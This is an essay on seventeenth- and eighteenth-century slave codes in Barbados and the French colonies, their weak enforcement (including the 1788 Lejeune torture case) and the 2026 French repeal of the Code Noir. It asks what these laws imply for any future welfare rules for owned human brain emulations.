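# Slave codes as welfare regulation, and what they imply for owned or leased human emulations

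## Slave codes, welfare floors and emulated workers

A slave code was a body of law that set the status of enslaved people, the powers of their owners and any limits on those powers. European empires, their colonies and later the American slave states had such laws from the seventeenth century into the nineteenth. Many of these laws required owners to provide food or clothing and forbade certain punishments. The people they protected were still property, so an owner could sell them, leave them to heirs, rent them out or lose them to a creditor.

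Emulated workers would be computer models of human brains, running on somebody else's hardware. None exist yet, but economists have already argued over whether companies would own them. If companies did, legislators might adopt the compromise in the slave codes, which guaranteed a minimum standard of treatment but left ownership in place. The history of those codes is probably the fullest record of how that compromise works.

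### Duties on owners, controls on the enslaved

In 1661, the Barbados assembly passed the first comprehensive slave code in an English colony. Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, an online collection of statutes, traces the code's influence to Jamaica, South Carolina and Antigua, among other places. The only surviving versions date to 1667, after two rounds of amendment, though they keep the signature of 1661, according to Holly Brewer's introduction to the act in Slavery, Law, and Power's *The Barbados Code*.

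Most of the twenty-three clauses control the enslaved, or recruit free people to help control them. Enslaved people could not leave a plantation without a ticket giving the time of departure and the time allowed for return, and a master who let someone out without one forfeited 500 pounds of sugar. Overseers had to search the slaves' houses twice a week for runaways and every fortnight for weapons and stolen goods. An enslaved person who struck a Christian was severely whipped, and for a second offence the constable also slit the offender's nose and burned the face. Two justices and three freeholders tried capital charges, without a jury of twelve. Codes elsewhere also commonly forbade gatherings, and many barred enslaved people from testifying against white people.

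The duties on owners take up much less space. Owners had to supply clothes once a year: drawers and a cap for a man, and a petticoat for a woman. The assembly set no food ration and no penalty for owners who failed to supply the clothes. If an enslaved person died or lost a limb while being punished for running away, or for any other offence against the master, nobody was liable. But an owner who killed deliberately, out of wantonness or cruelty, had to pay a fine.

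The preamble explains why the law includes any protection at all. The drafters did not want to leave slaves to the whims of every cruel person. They meant to protect slaves as they protected other goods and chattels and also, in the transcription by Slavery, Law, and Power, "somewhat further as being created Men", so they knew they were legislating about human beings. The preamble of a later island act, in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, states the same double purpose of restraining the enslaved and granting them "Encouragements and Allowances".

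Chattels are property other than land, and slaves were not always classed as chattels. Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World lists a Barbados act of 1668 that declared the island's slaves to be real estate. The act changed their class of property without freeing any of them.

### What a welfare floor can leave out

A welfare floor is the minimum treatment that the law requires for a being, whatever its status. It might guarantee a certain amount of food or a day of rest, or limit the number of lashes. Animal cruelty laws set a floor for livestock. A floor can coexist with ownership because it limits how owners use their power without taking it away.

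A being can have a welfare floor and still lack standing, the legal capacity to bring a claim in one's own name. One duty of care in the Barbados act did carry a sanction. The provost marshal, the officer who held captured runaways, had to give them enough food and drink, and if a prisoner died for want of food or dry lodging, he was liable to the prisoner's owner.

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson divides self-ownership into separate property rights over one's pain, actions and income. On his account, a slave is someone for whom another person owns all of these rights. A limit on whipping gives back part of the right over pain, but the owner still decides what work the person does and keeps the proceeds. The Barbados assembly came closest to granting an income when it offered 500 pounds of sugar to any enslaved person who caught a runaway absent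 for about a year. Anyone who cheated the captor of the reward forfeited 3,000 pounds, a third of it to the captor. But the captor's master spent the money, on clothes with a red rose badge.

Finally, a welfare floor need not include a way out, such as a right to buy one's freedom, change owners or simply leave. Without one, the floor is harder to enforce. A free worker can quit when an employer breaks the rules, and the threat of quitting does some of what an inspector would do. A worker who would be hunted down and returned under the law can rely only on an inspector, if there is one. Some later codes did grant legal standing or a way out, so we can ask how much difference these rights made.

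### What a brain emulation would be, and how far the science has got

An emulation, or "em" in Hanson's shorthand, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without reproducing their internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it was missing, because it would contain the same causal machinery as the brain.

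To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of a living brain. Then they preserve the dead tissue, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace every connection to produce a wiring map called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model from the map, fit it to the recordings and test it, ideally in a virtual or robotic body.

Nothing close to a human emulation exists. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, of which researchers had fully checked 104. Teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, but they estimated the wiring from medical scans. One such model ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Recording every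 neuron in a living human brain looks permanently infeasible, so a human emulation would require inferring what neurons do from how they look and connect, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Most of the excitement has been about the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a fly connectome of more than 127,000 neurons into a working model, using a single fitted number to scale the strength of every connection. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that it matched 91% of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a model of this kind to a virtual body and obtained several behaviours from it. The Decoder pointed out in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that Eon's published code included the brain model but not the link to the body, which was the new part.

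Then in September 2026, a newly released map of the male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, prompted a wave of online demonstrations in which fly brains appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how they worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers guess or fit the rest. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and he wrote that getting that loop to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem. This is hard to reconcile with Eon's announcement, and until Eon releases the missing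 part, it is safer to rely on Mineault's assessment.

Mice are much further off. The largest densely reconstructed volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's roughly 70 million neurons. Eon plans a mouse emulation within two years. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, is more cautious, estimating in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could bring the mapping alone down to about five years and $100 million. He thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre that had a scientist on the report, gives a similar guess. Earlier forecasts in this field are a reason for some caution about these. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report concedes that several goals of the Blue Brain Project, begun in 2005 to simulate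 a rodent brain, were harder to reach than expected.

### Why anyone compares the two

Whoever controls a program can usually store it, run it on several machines, rent it out or delete it, and the same would be true of an emulation. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy built on these abilities, in which one emulation is trained for a job and copied a million times, and each copy wakes with the same memories and mental habits. He expects wages to fall close to the cost of renting the hardware. He also expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft", the copying of a mind without its consent, because it could lead to torture and slavery. He and the economist Bryan Caplan disagree sharply about how common lawful ownership of emulations would be.

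An emulated worker would have a human mind. In Hanson's account, the first emulations would come from scans of people at the peak of successful careers, so they would remember being free and would presumably have opinions about being leased. Even an emulation that nobody owned would depend on the machine's owner to keep existing.

All this matters morally only if an emulation can suffer, which people dispute. Some philosophers hold that experience depends on how a brain is organised, in which case a faithful copy would have it. Others think it needs living tissue. The science does not settle the question. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, and Schons writes that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to consciousness. The dispute also arose over the fly demonstrations, when one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly.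 Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. He is probably right about models this crude, but what a complete human emulation would feel remains unknown.

Establishing that emulations can suffer might protect them less than one would hope. The Barbados legislators had no doubt that enslaved people were human and could suffer, but they still granted immunity for deaths under punishment.

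### The questions to put to each code

Any law that protects property from its owner raises the same five questions: what protection it provided for, who could complain, who inspected, what the penalty was, and what happened in practice.

For the first, the Barbados act requires a yearly set of clothes and sets a fine for deliberate killing. It contains no procedure by which an enslaved person could complain of a master, even though the assembly accepted enslaved people's evidence when it protected the owner. A court could convict someone accused of luring slaves away from their owner on the word of those slaves, provided that the circumstances fitted.

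Inspection also applied only to the slaves. Overseers had to search the slaves' houses for runaways, and one who failed to do so lost 100 pounds of sugar, half of it to whoever informed on him. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the slaves had received their clothes, and informers got no reward for reporting that they had not.

The penalties give a fair idea of the assembly's priorities. Anyone who was holding another owner's runaway when the act came out and failed to hand the person over in time owed the owner 10,000 pounds of sugar. An owner who wilfully killed his own slave owed the treasury 3,000 pounds of sugar. The fine was the same for a landowner who kept too few Christian servants for his acreage, a rule meant to keep the enslaved from outnumbering everyone else by too much. An owner who killed a slave also lost the slave's sale value, and legislators may have counted on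 that loss to deter him, though it would have deterred him less when the person was old or sick.

Answering the last question requires going beyond the statute to court files, inspectors' reports and registers of complaints. Owners or officials wrote most of these records, and gaps in them are hard to interpret. If nobody could complain under a code, there will be very few complaints on record, however badly owners behaved.

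## The Code Noir of 1685: what it granted and what it withheld

In March 1685, twenty-four years after the Barbados act, Louis XIV gave France its own slave law. *The Code Noir* set out sixty articles for the French Caribbean, covering religion, food, punishment, inheritance and manumission (the freeing of a slave by the owner). Mathiasin (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi portant abrogation du Code noir*, a report to the French National Assembly, dates the name "Code Noir" to 1718, when it meant the whole body of French colonial slave law.

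In the edict, the king adopted most of the slave law that colonial councils had already made and added rules on religion. Martinique's council, for example, had ordered hanging in the 1670s for slaves who struck a white person or stayed away for three months. Slavery conflicted with legal precedent in France itself, where a royal edict of 1315 held that everyone should be born free and the high court at Bordeaux had freed a shipload of African captives in 1571. The edict of 1685 avoided this conflict by applying only in the colonies.

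### What masters owed

Louis XIV's Code Noir required much more of owners than the Barbados assembly, which asked them for clothes once a year. Every week a master had to give each slave aged ten or over two and a half jars of cassava flour, or three cassavas weighing at least two and a half pounds each, together with two pounds of salt beef or three pounds of fish. Weaned children under ten got half. The master could substitute equivalent food, but articles 23 and 24 banned two cheaper options, handing out cane brandy instead of food and giving people a free day each week to feed themselves. Planters were presumably doing both. Each slave was also owed two canvas outfits a year or a length of canvas, whichever the master preferred.

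Masters also had to feed and care for slaves who were old or sick, including the incurable. If a master abandoned someone, the hospital took the person in and charged the master six sols a day. John Garrigus, who translated the edict, puts the price of a slave in this period at about 1,000 livres. At twenty sols to the livre, the hospital's charge came to about 110 livres a year, more than a tenth of that price, for someone who might never work again. A master who wanted to save money therefore had a reason to neglect people at home, where the hospital would not find them.

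The Code barred masters from making slaves work on Sundays and Catholic holidays, from midnight to midnight. If royal officers found slaves at work, the master faced a fine and lost both the sugar and the slaves. This was probably the easiest of the master's duties to enforce, because anyone passing could see a gang working in the cane on a Sunday, and the officer needed no testimony from the slaves.

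Article 42 let masters chain their slaves and beat them with rods or cords. The master alone decided whether a slave deserved punishment, and there was no maximum number of strokes. Masters who tortured or mutilated slaves faced criminal prosecution and confiscation of the slaves, but the Code had courts mutilate runaways. Under article 38, a court cut off the ears of a runaway who had been gone for a month and branded one shoulder. For a second month's absence it cut a hamstring and branded the other shoulder, and for a third it imposed death.

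Article 43 required royal officers to prosecute any master or overseer who killed a slave, and to fit the punishment to the atrocity of the circumstances. On paper, this was tougher than the fine in Barbados. But the article also let the officers absolve the killer without a royal pardon, so a sympathetic local court could end the matter.

The edict prohibited seizing or selling a husband, wife and children below puberty separately if they all had the same master. If an owner sold one of them anyway, the buyer could claim the rest for nothing. This gave the buyer a reason to enforce the rule, so the family did not have to complain to anyone. The rule did not protect couples with different masters or older children. Slaves also needed their master's consent to marry, so an owner who wanted to remain free to sell a couple separately could refuse it.

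Confiscation, the heaviest penalty on masters in several articles, did little for the people confiscated. It took them from a cruel owner and gave them to a different one. Under article 9, a master who fathered children with a woman he owned lost her and the children to the royal hospital, which could never free them. She and the children went free only if he had been unmarried and then married her in church. A woman in this position might therefore not want the law enforced.

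### Working out the ration

The food rule can be converted into calories with some guesswork. The flour was measured in jars, whose size varied locally, but the alternative, three cassavas, was set by weight. The French text uses the word *cassave*, which normally means flat bread made from cassava, so these were probably loaves weighing seven and a half pounds in all. The old French pound was about 490 grams. The energy values below are rounded assumptions based on modern foods.

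| Part of the ration | Grams a day | Assumed kcal per 100 g | Kcal a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava bread, 7.5 pounds a week | 525 | 340 | 1,785 |
| Salt beef, 2 pounds a week | 140 | 225 | 315 |
| Or dried salt fish, 3 pounds a week | 210 | 290 | 610 |

An adult on bread and beef therefore got about 2,100 kcal a day, and one on bread and fish about 2,400. Fattier beef or wetter fish would change these totals by one or two hundred kcal. If the cassavas were raw roots, which have less than half the energy of the bread, the ration would have been below 1,500 kcal with either beef or fish.

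Digging cane holes and cutting cane surely count as heavy labour. The joint guidelines that the UN's food and health agencies and the United Nations University drew up in 2001 put the energy needs of a vigorous way of life at 2.0 to 2.4 times what a body uses at rest. A young man of 60 kilograms uses about 1,600 kcal a day at rest, so he would need 3,200 to 3,800. A woman of 55 kilograms would need about 2,600 to 3,100. These figures are a benchmark for heavy labour in general and are not based on measurements from seventeenth-century plantations.

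On these figures, the legal ration covered about 55% to 75% of a male field hand's needs and perhaps two thirds to nine tenths of a female field hand's. It included no extra food for the harvest or for pregnancy. Cassava is nearly all starch, so almost all the protein had to come from the beef or fish.

Nobody can cut cane for years on a deficit of a thousand calories a day, so the people who survived must have been getting other food from gardens, fishing, the market or elsewhere. Article 24 forbade masters to give slaves a free day instead of the ration, but it did not forbid a garden in addition to it. Article 19 let slaves sell fruit, vegetables and firewood if their masters gave them a ticket, which implies that they had such goods to sell. So even a master who fully obeyed article 22 was probably relying on the people he owned to provide some of their own food in whatever time he left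 them.

### Complaint without standing

Unlike the Barbados act, Article 26 of the French edict gave enslaved people a way to complain about a master, which was surprisingly generous for its date.

In modern terms, the edict created a public prosecutor for cruelty and neglect. A slave whose master failed to provide the required food, clothing and support could report this to the king's attorney and give him a statement, and the attorney would prosecute the master at no cost to the slave. The attorney could also act without a complaint from the slave if he learned of the neglect another way. The same procedure applied to barbarous and inhumane treatment.

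The weakness becomes clear in Article 31, which barred slaves from being a party to any civil case, as plaintiff or defendant, and from joining a criminal case as a civil party, the French procedure by which a victim seeks compensation within a prosecution. The National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir" (The Black Code)* ends the article by providing for compensation when someone has abused a slave, but omits who is to seek it. The French text gives that right to the master. An owner could therefore sue a stranger who beat an enslaved man, but a man beaten by his owner could turn only to the attorney.

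The slave could therefore start a case but had no control over it. If the attorney did nothing, because he was busy, was friendly with the master or owned a plantation himself, the slave could not appeal, demand reasons or go to court without him.

Cases were also hard to prove. Under article 30, judges who heard slaves as witnesses could use their testimony only as a memorandum to guide the investigation, and could not draw any presumption, conjecture or proof from it. A slave's complaint that opened a case therefore could not help to prove it. The attorney would need free witnesses, and on most plantations those were the master, his family and his overseer. A wound or an unburied body might be enough evidence on its own, but it is hard to see how anyone would have proved a year of short rations.

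Complaining was also risky. No article protected a complainant from a beating, which the master could impose whenever he thought it deserved. People from several plantations who met to compare grievances would break article 16, which forbade slaves of different masters to gather, by day or night, and set whipping and branding as the minimum penalty.

Article 26 sets no fixed penalty for withholding food from slaves either, although the edict fines a master ten livres for letting his slaves sell sugar cane and sets a fine of 300 pounds of sugar a day for sheltering a runaway. As in Barbados, the inspectors watched the slaves. Article 20 stationed two people in every market to examine the goods that slaves brought in and check the tickets from their masters. Nobody had the job of visiting plantations to weigh the cassava, and only the colonial court records can show whether the king's attorneys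 ever looked for violations.

### What the law made of the person

Article 44 declares slaves to be *meubles*, or movables. French law divided property into movables and immovables, roughly goods and land, so the edict classed slaves as goods. Canadian Mysteries' *Extracts from the Black Code, 1685* translates the word correctly, but Garrigus's text and the National Park Service's both have "charges", which makes the sentence nearly meaningless.

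The rest of the article lists the consequences. Slaves entered the common property of a married couple. Heirs divided them equally, with no extra share for the eldest son. A creditor with a mortgage on an estate could not pursue a slave who had passed to a new owner. Feudal dues on land did not apply to them. These rules were meant to keep wills, marriages and debts in order. The Barbados assembly had settled the same sort of question the other way in 1668, when it made slaves real estate.

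Article 28 did more damage to everyday life by barring slaves from owning anything. Whatever they earned by their work or received as a gift belonged to the master, and their parents and children could inherit none of it. Any promise they made was void because they had no legal capacity to make contracts. The master therefore owned the vegetables in their gardens, including those they needed because the ration was too little to sustain a day's work.

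The edict treated slaves as responsible for their actions. A slave who struck the master, his wife or their children in the face, or drew blood, was to die. Article 40 compensated masters whose slaves were executed after the master denounced them. Before the execution, the authorities had two leading residents estimate the slave's value, and the colony raised that sum by a levy on every slave in it. Without compensation, owners would have had a reason to hide crimes by valuable workers. Both online translations have the master paying the money, but in the French he receives it, which is the only reading that makes sense of the levy.

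Only the master could free a slave, and a master aged twenty or over could do so without giving any reason. Freed people then had the same rights as people born free, apart from a duty of particular respect towards the former master and his family. This was a striking grant of equality for its time. But slaves had no right to buy their freedom, and because article 28 gave all their savings to the master, they legally had no money to buy it with.

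### The Louisiana edict of 1724

The crown issued versions of the law for other colonies, through letters patent for the Indian Ocean islands in December 1723 and an edict for Louisiana in March 1724. The Louisiana edict kept the basic design. Slaves were still movable property and could not sue, but they could report neglect to the king's attorney.

The Louisiana edict was less definite about food. Instead of setting weekly weights, as the 1685 edict had, the king asked Louisiana's Superior Council, the colony's highest court, to advise on what masters should provide and to set provisional amounts. This may have been reasonable, since Louisiana was not a sugar island and people there ate different things. But it moved the decision from Versailles to a body of colonists, and a slave in New Orleans could not cite a fixed amount in the edict.

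It also became harder to free a slave, since a master now had to be twenty-five and have the Council's permission. The edict banned marriage between white and Black people, which ended the rule in article 9 that freed a woman and her children when her owner married her. Mathiasin describes the same pattern in French slave law generally over the eighteenth century. Legislators strengthened the penalties for ill-treatment because they feared that abuse would cause revolts, while restricting slaves' movement, independent work and chances of manumission.

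The National Park Service prints the 1685 text for readers interested in St Louis because, it says, the text captures the essence of the later law. That is fair for the rules on property and punishment but misleading for those on food and manumission, where the differences would have mattered a great deal to enslaved people.

### A thing, or a person under subjection

French scholars disagree about whether the edict treats slaves as things or as persons. The philosopher Louis Sala-Molins, whose *Le Code Noir ou le calvaire de Canaan* did much to bring the text back to public attention, reads it as a law that turned human beings into things. In a passage that Mathiasin quotes, he writes that it maps out the life and death of people whose destiny was to leave no trace. The legal historian Jean-François Niort considers this a misreading. He argues that the slave in the Code Noir is a person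 in extreme subjection, and that *meuble* is a technical term in property law that determines how slaves pass between owners.

Much of the text supports Niort. The Code provides for slaves to be baptised, buried in consecrated ground and tried for assault, none of which would make sense for furniture. Article 11 forbids masters to force slaves to marry against their will, which presupposes that they have a will and that it matters. Article 44 is indeed about heirs and creditors.

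The label of property still did harm. Sale, seizure and inheritance broke up people's lives, and they followed from being property, whatever else the law recognised. The historian Frédéric Régent, also quoted by Mathiasin, observes that French slave law contains duties of masters and no rights of slaves, which seems to me decisive. He adds that slaves did not know about the provisions in their favour. If he is right, they did not know about the right to complain in article 26.

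The disagreement between Sala-Molins and Niort matters less in practice than its intensity suggests. Both can agree that a slave could not own property, sue, give testimony that carried legal weight, or leave. Calling the slave a person does not grant any of those powers, but it does rule out the excuse that lawmakers thought they were regulating objects, since they provided for slaves' souls.

Jeremy Bentham took a kinder view of the edict than either of them. In a long footnote on the legal treatment of animals in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he writes that the law in many places still treats slaves as English law treats animals. But the French, he says, have already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being "without redress to the caprice of a tormentor", and he cites Louis XIV's Code Noir. He hopes people will one day see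 that the number of legs is no better a reason. His famous line about whether animals can suffer comes a few sentences later.

Bentham's description of the edict is half right. Articles 26, 42 and 43 did offer redress against a tormentor, but the right to pursue it belonged to the king's attorney, not the slave. Bentham may not have minded, because he wanted much the same for animals. In the same footnote he accepts that people may kill and eat them, and objects only to tormenting them. That is an argument for minimum welfare standards for beings who remain property, and the Code Noir was a reasonable precedent for it. It was a much worse precedent for freeing slaves, which Bentham also favoured.

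### The repeal of 2026

France abolished slavery for good in 1848, but Parliament never expressly repealed the edict. Most lawyers thought this made no difference, because a later law implicitly repeals an earlier one that contradicts it. The specialists Mathiasin consulted held that the abolitions of 1794 and 1848 had both repealed the edict this way. But a judge has to recognise an implicit repeal in the course of a dispute, and once slavery had ended, no dispute about the Code Noir could reach a court.

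In May 2025 deputies raised this with the prime minister, François Bayrou, who conceded the point and promised a bill. Max Mathiasin, the deputy for Guadeloupe who wrote the report, introduced a bill that September. The National Assembly passed it on 28 May 2026 by 254 votes to none, according to ICTJ's *France’s Parliament Votes to Repeal Slavery-Era Black Code* (2026).

Nobody defended the code, so the main legal argument was over whether to repeal it or declare it void from the start. The bill declared the edict "abrogés" (repealed). Nilor, Nadeau and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, proposed "abolis ab initio" (abolished from the start). They argued that a repeal ends a law for the future but leaves everything done under it valid. Parliament had repealed 115 obsolete laws together in 2022 without suggesting that they were unlawful, and they did not want the Code Noir treated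 the same way. They also feared that a mere repeal would rule out reparations. A Socialist proposal from William, Bellay and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°CL11*, would have kept the word "repealed" and added that the texts were deemed illegal.

The replies are in the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du jeudi 28 mai 2026* (2026), the transcript of the debate. Naïma Moutchou, the minister for the overseas territories, answered that the code had been perfectly legal, and that this was the terrible thing about it. Declaring it void, she said, would mean pretending it had never existed. Mathiasin agreed. On reparations, he replied that because a repeal leaves the past standing, people can still take account of it and one day discuss compensation. Marcellin Nadeau objected that this confused history with law. Annulment erases the legal act, he said, but not the traces of the past. He gave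 the example of a civil servant struck from the rolls for misconduct, whose career, in law, never existed.

Nadeau is right to keep the two apart, and Moutchou's fear that annulment would erase the memory of slavery seems exaggerated. But it is hard to see why reparations should depend on the choice of verb, since Parliament compensated the slave owners by an ordinary statute in 1849 and could compensate descendants the same way. The Assemblée nationale rejected the amendment. It instead condemned the code, without claiming that it was never law, by adding an article to its *Proposition de loi portant abrogation du « code noir »* (2026). The article recognises that the texts which reduced human beings to movable property are inseparable from the crime against humanity of slavery and the slave trade.

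The Senate approved the bill unchanged on 20 October 2026. Fakti.bg's *French Senate passes bill to repeal Code Noir* gives the result as 320 to 0, with 18 abstentions and 10 senators not taking part. The communist group abstained, according to the AFP report carried by Boursorama. One of its members, Évelyne Corbière Naminzo of Réunion, complained that the bill did not name the texts for the Indian Ocean. Moutchou replied that any list risked leaving something out. The Assemblée nationale had addressed this in committee, in a note explaining the final wording that names both the letters patent of 1723 and the Louisiana edict of 1724.

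Fontan (2026) reports in *Le Code noir officiellement abrogé* that the law repealing the Code Noir, no. 2026-1015 of 2 November 2026, appeared in the *Journal officiel*, the French government gazette, the following day. The government has a year to give Parliament a list of the colonial-era provisions still in force overseas.

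## Enforcing the French rules: the Lejeune case and the inspections of the 1840s

From 1685 the king's attorneys in the French Caribbean could prosecute a master for starving, torturing or killing a slave. Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, is the best place to see how often they did so. By 1789 nearly half a million enslaved people lived there, more than in all the other French colonies combined. In *Prosecuting Torture* (Ghachem, 2011), the legal historian Malick Ghachem lists every such prosecution he came across in his research, and there are four besides the case the article is about.

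In 1724 a court at Petit-Goâve convicted a master who had burned a woman's feet and legs so badly that she died. He paid a fine and spent three months in prison. Two years later the court at Léogane sent a slave driver to the galleys for three years for killing a slave in a fit of anger. In 1780 judges at Port-au-Prince had a colonist whipped, branded and sent to the galleys for life for slitting the throats of two runaways he had captured. The fourth case, against a man named Maguero, came in 1788. The heavier sentences seem to have gone to men who killed somebody else's slaves, as one would expect of courts protecting property, but four cases are too few to prove it.

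The list may well be incomplete. In the first half of the century, officials acting on royal orders periodically destroyed the records of slaves' criminal trials, and they may have destroyed other papers too. But unless a great many prosecutions are missing, masters seem to have had little reason to fear the law.

The crown knew that masters were ignoring its ban on private torture. In 1712 Louis XIV issued a second ban, with a fine of 500 livres for each offence, about half the price of a slave. He wrote that planters were torturing people with a cruelty unheard of even among the most barbarous nations. He also complained that the victims could not work for long periods afterwards and that others ran away in fear. The king was also partly defending his own monopoly on torture, since planters who suspected a slave of a crime were to hand the suspect to the courts, where a judge could order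 torture. In one case that Ghachem cites, a man confessed to poisoning when his master tortured him but took it back at his trial, so the judge had him tortured twice more and he confessed again.

### The ordinances of 1784 and 1785

By the 1780s many owners lived in France and left their estates to attorneys, who handled the business, and managers, who ran the work. An owner in Paris or Bordeaux could not see whether his manager was cheating him or working people to death for one good harvest.

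In December 1784 the crown issued an ordinance on attorneys and managers in Saint-Domingue. It required them to keep registers of work, births, deaths and spending, and barred them from giving any slave more than fifty lashes. Slaves were to have a midday break and small plots of their own to grow food. Independent commissioners were to investigate breaches.

The registers were a cleverer idea than the right of complaint in article 26 of the Code Noir. A complaint was of little use without free witnesses, but a register showing thirty burials in a year would have been evidence no matter who complained. The registers' obvious weakness was that the manager kept them and could falsify them.

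Colonists were still furious, because they saw the ordinance as the king interfering between master and slave. The high court at Le Cap, the main town of the north, refused to register it, so under French practice it could not take effect in that court's district. In December 1785 the king issued a softer version. People accused of mismanagement could now appeal against the commissioners' findings. Slaves owed "respect and obedience" to agents and overseers as well as to their masters, and the king ordered those agents to punish insubordination and neglect. He also pardoned every crime committed against a slave before the new rules were published, unless a case had already begun.

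Ghachem notes that the pardon is perhaps the most telling change. The crown gave up enforcing its existing limits to get the new ones into law.

In 1787 the crown replaced the Le Cap court with an elected Chamber of Agriculture, which became the northern colonists' only representative body. The colonists added the change to their grievances about despotism. The historian Philippe Haudrère writes that abolitionists had demanded the ordinance of 1784, but Ghachem finds no evidence for this and suspects that Haudrère confused the reaction to the law with its cause. France's main antislavery society also began only in 1788, four years after the ordinance. Absent owners' worry about their investments is enough to explain most of the ordinance.

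### Zabeth and Marie-Rose

Planters in Saint-Domingue feared poison. Anyone who cooked or carried water could poison a household, and colonists still remembered François Macandal, whom the authorities had burned alive in 1758 as the leader of a supposed poisoning conspiracy. Disease probably caused many of the deaths that planters blamed on poison, but few of them could tell the difference.

In March 1788 Nicolas Lejeune, who grew coffee at Plaisance in the north, decided that poison was killing his slaves. C. L. R. James writes in *The Black Jacobins*, his history of the Haitian Revolution, that Lejeune killed four people and then tortured two women, Zabeth and Marie-Rose, to make them confess. He burned their feet, legs and elbows, gagging them and then taking out the gag so that they could speak, but neither confessed. He told his other slaves that he would kill anyone who reported him.

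Fourteen of them went to Le Cap and reported him anyway. Article 26 left the next step to the king's officers, and this time they acted. Investigators found both women alive on the estate, in chains, their burned limbs rotting. An iron collar had cut into one woman's neck so deeply that she could not swallow. Lejeune produced a box which he said contained her poison. They opened it and found tobacco and rat droppings. Both women died, and Lejeune disappeared before anyone could arrest him.

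The case was about as strong as one under French slave law could be. The usual obstacle was that slaves' testimony did not count as proof, but here officials had seen the injuries themselves while the victims were still alive. The accused had fled. He could not claim that he was doing roughly what a court would have done, because in 1780 the king had abolished the torture of suspects to obtain confessions. Ghachem found no sign that anyone raised this last point during the case.

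At the hearing, the fourteen slaves repeated their earlier statements. Seven white witnesses spoke for Lejeune, and two of his stewards cleared him completely. The planters of Plaisance petitioned for each of the fourteen to receive fifty lashes, the most a manager could legally give under an ordinance the planters strongly disliked. The new Chamber of Agriculture asked the authorities only to banish Lejeune from the colony, and seventy northern planters sent a similar petition. Lejeune's father targeted one of the investigators and challenged his evidence.

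The two most senior officials in Saint-Domingue wanted a conviction: the governor, Alexandre de Vincent, and the intendant, François Barbé de Marbois, who ran the civil administration. In August they told the naval minister in Paris that the case was a "unique opportunity" to stop such cruelties by making an example of one man.

The judges at Le Cap delayed and then dismissed the charges. The prosecutor appealed to Port-au-Prince, which now had the colony's only high court. The intendant chose the court's oldest member to present the case, thinking he could trust him. The man stayed away on the day, and the court acquitted Lejeune.

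### The argument about obedience

Lejeune's defenders argued mainly that punishing him would endanger every white person in Saint-Domingue, and made little effort to claim that he had been gentle. Lejeune put the argument more frankly than most. Slaves outnumbered white people by more than ten to one, so soldiers could not watch them all. The slaves hated their masters, and Lejeune admitted that their condition gave them every reason to. On this view, what stopped a slave from stabbing his master was the belief that the master had absolute power over him, not the law. If the courts punished a master because his own slaves had denounced him, every slave in the colony would learn that there was a higher power they could call on, and they would stop being afraid.

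Vincent and Barbé de Marbois also saw slaves as a threat. Officials had been calling them "domestic enemies" since the year of the Code Noir. But the two men drew the opposite conclusion, that people with no hope of redress would sooner or later turn to poison or revolt, so a master like Lejeune endangered his neighbours. Ghachem calls this reasoning strategic ethics. The two officials may also have felt pity for the two women, but they argued on grounds of security.

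Later events gave little support to the planters' argument. The planters got the acquittal, and slaves in the north went on living under masters whom the courts would not punish. Just over three years later, in August 1791, those slaves began the largest slave revolt in the history of the Americas. A conviction in 1788 might have brought the revolt on sooner, but terror with the full backing of the courts did not prevent it.

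The planters were right, though, that enslaved people who can complain effectively learn that their owner's power has limits, and estates like Lejeune's depended on nobody believing that. Seventy planters signed for Lejeune, and they cannot all have been torturers. If slavery has to depend on the owner's power seeming unlimited, then every owner will resist an enforceable welfare floor, including owners who would never burn anyone.

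### Inspectors on the estates

France abolished slavery in 1794, after the revolt in Saint-Domingue, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Saint-Domingue became independent as Haiti. In the colonies France kept, mainly Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Bourbon (now Réunion), masters still owned about a quarter of a million people in 1840. By then Britain had freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies, after a period of official inspection, and French politicians expected France to do the same eventually.

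A parliamentary commission advised in 1838 that moral and religious improvement should come first, and parliament voted 650,000 francs a year for it. Mackau, the navy minister, who was in charge of the colonies, later accounted for the money in a report to the king, *Compte rendu au Roi de l'emploi des fonds alloués, depuis 1839* (1846). Religion got 400,000 francs, half for priests and half for chapels, and schools got 200,000. The remaining 50,000 francs, a quarter of what chapels got, went to *patronage*, the protection of slaves by magistrates. It was to pay for nine new deputy prosecutors to act as inspectors, about one for every 28,000 enslaved people. Martinique and Guadeloupe were to get three each, Bourbon two and Guiana one.

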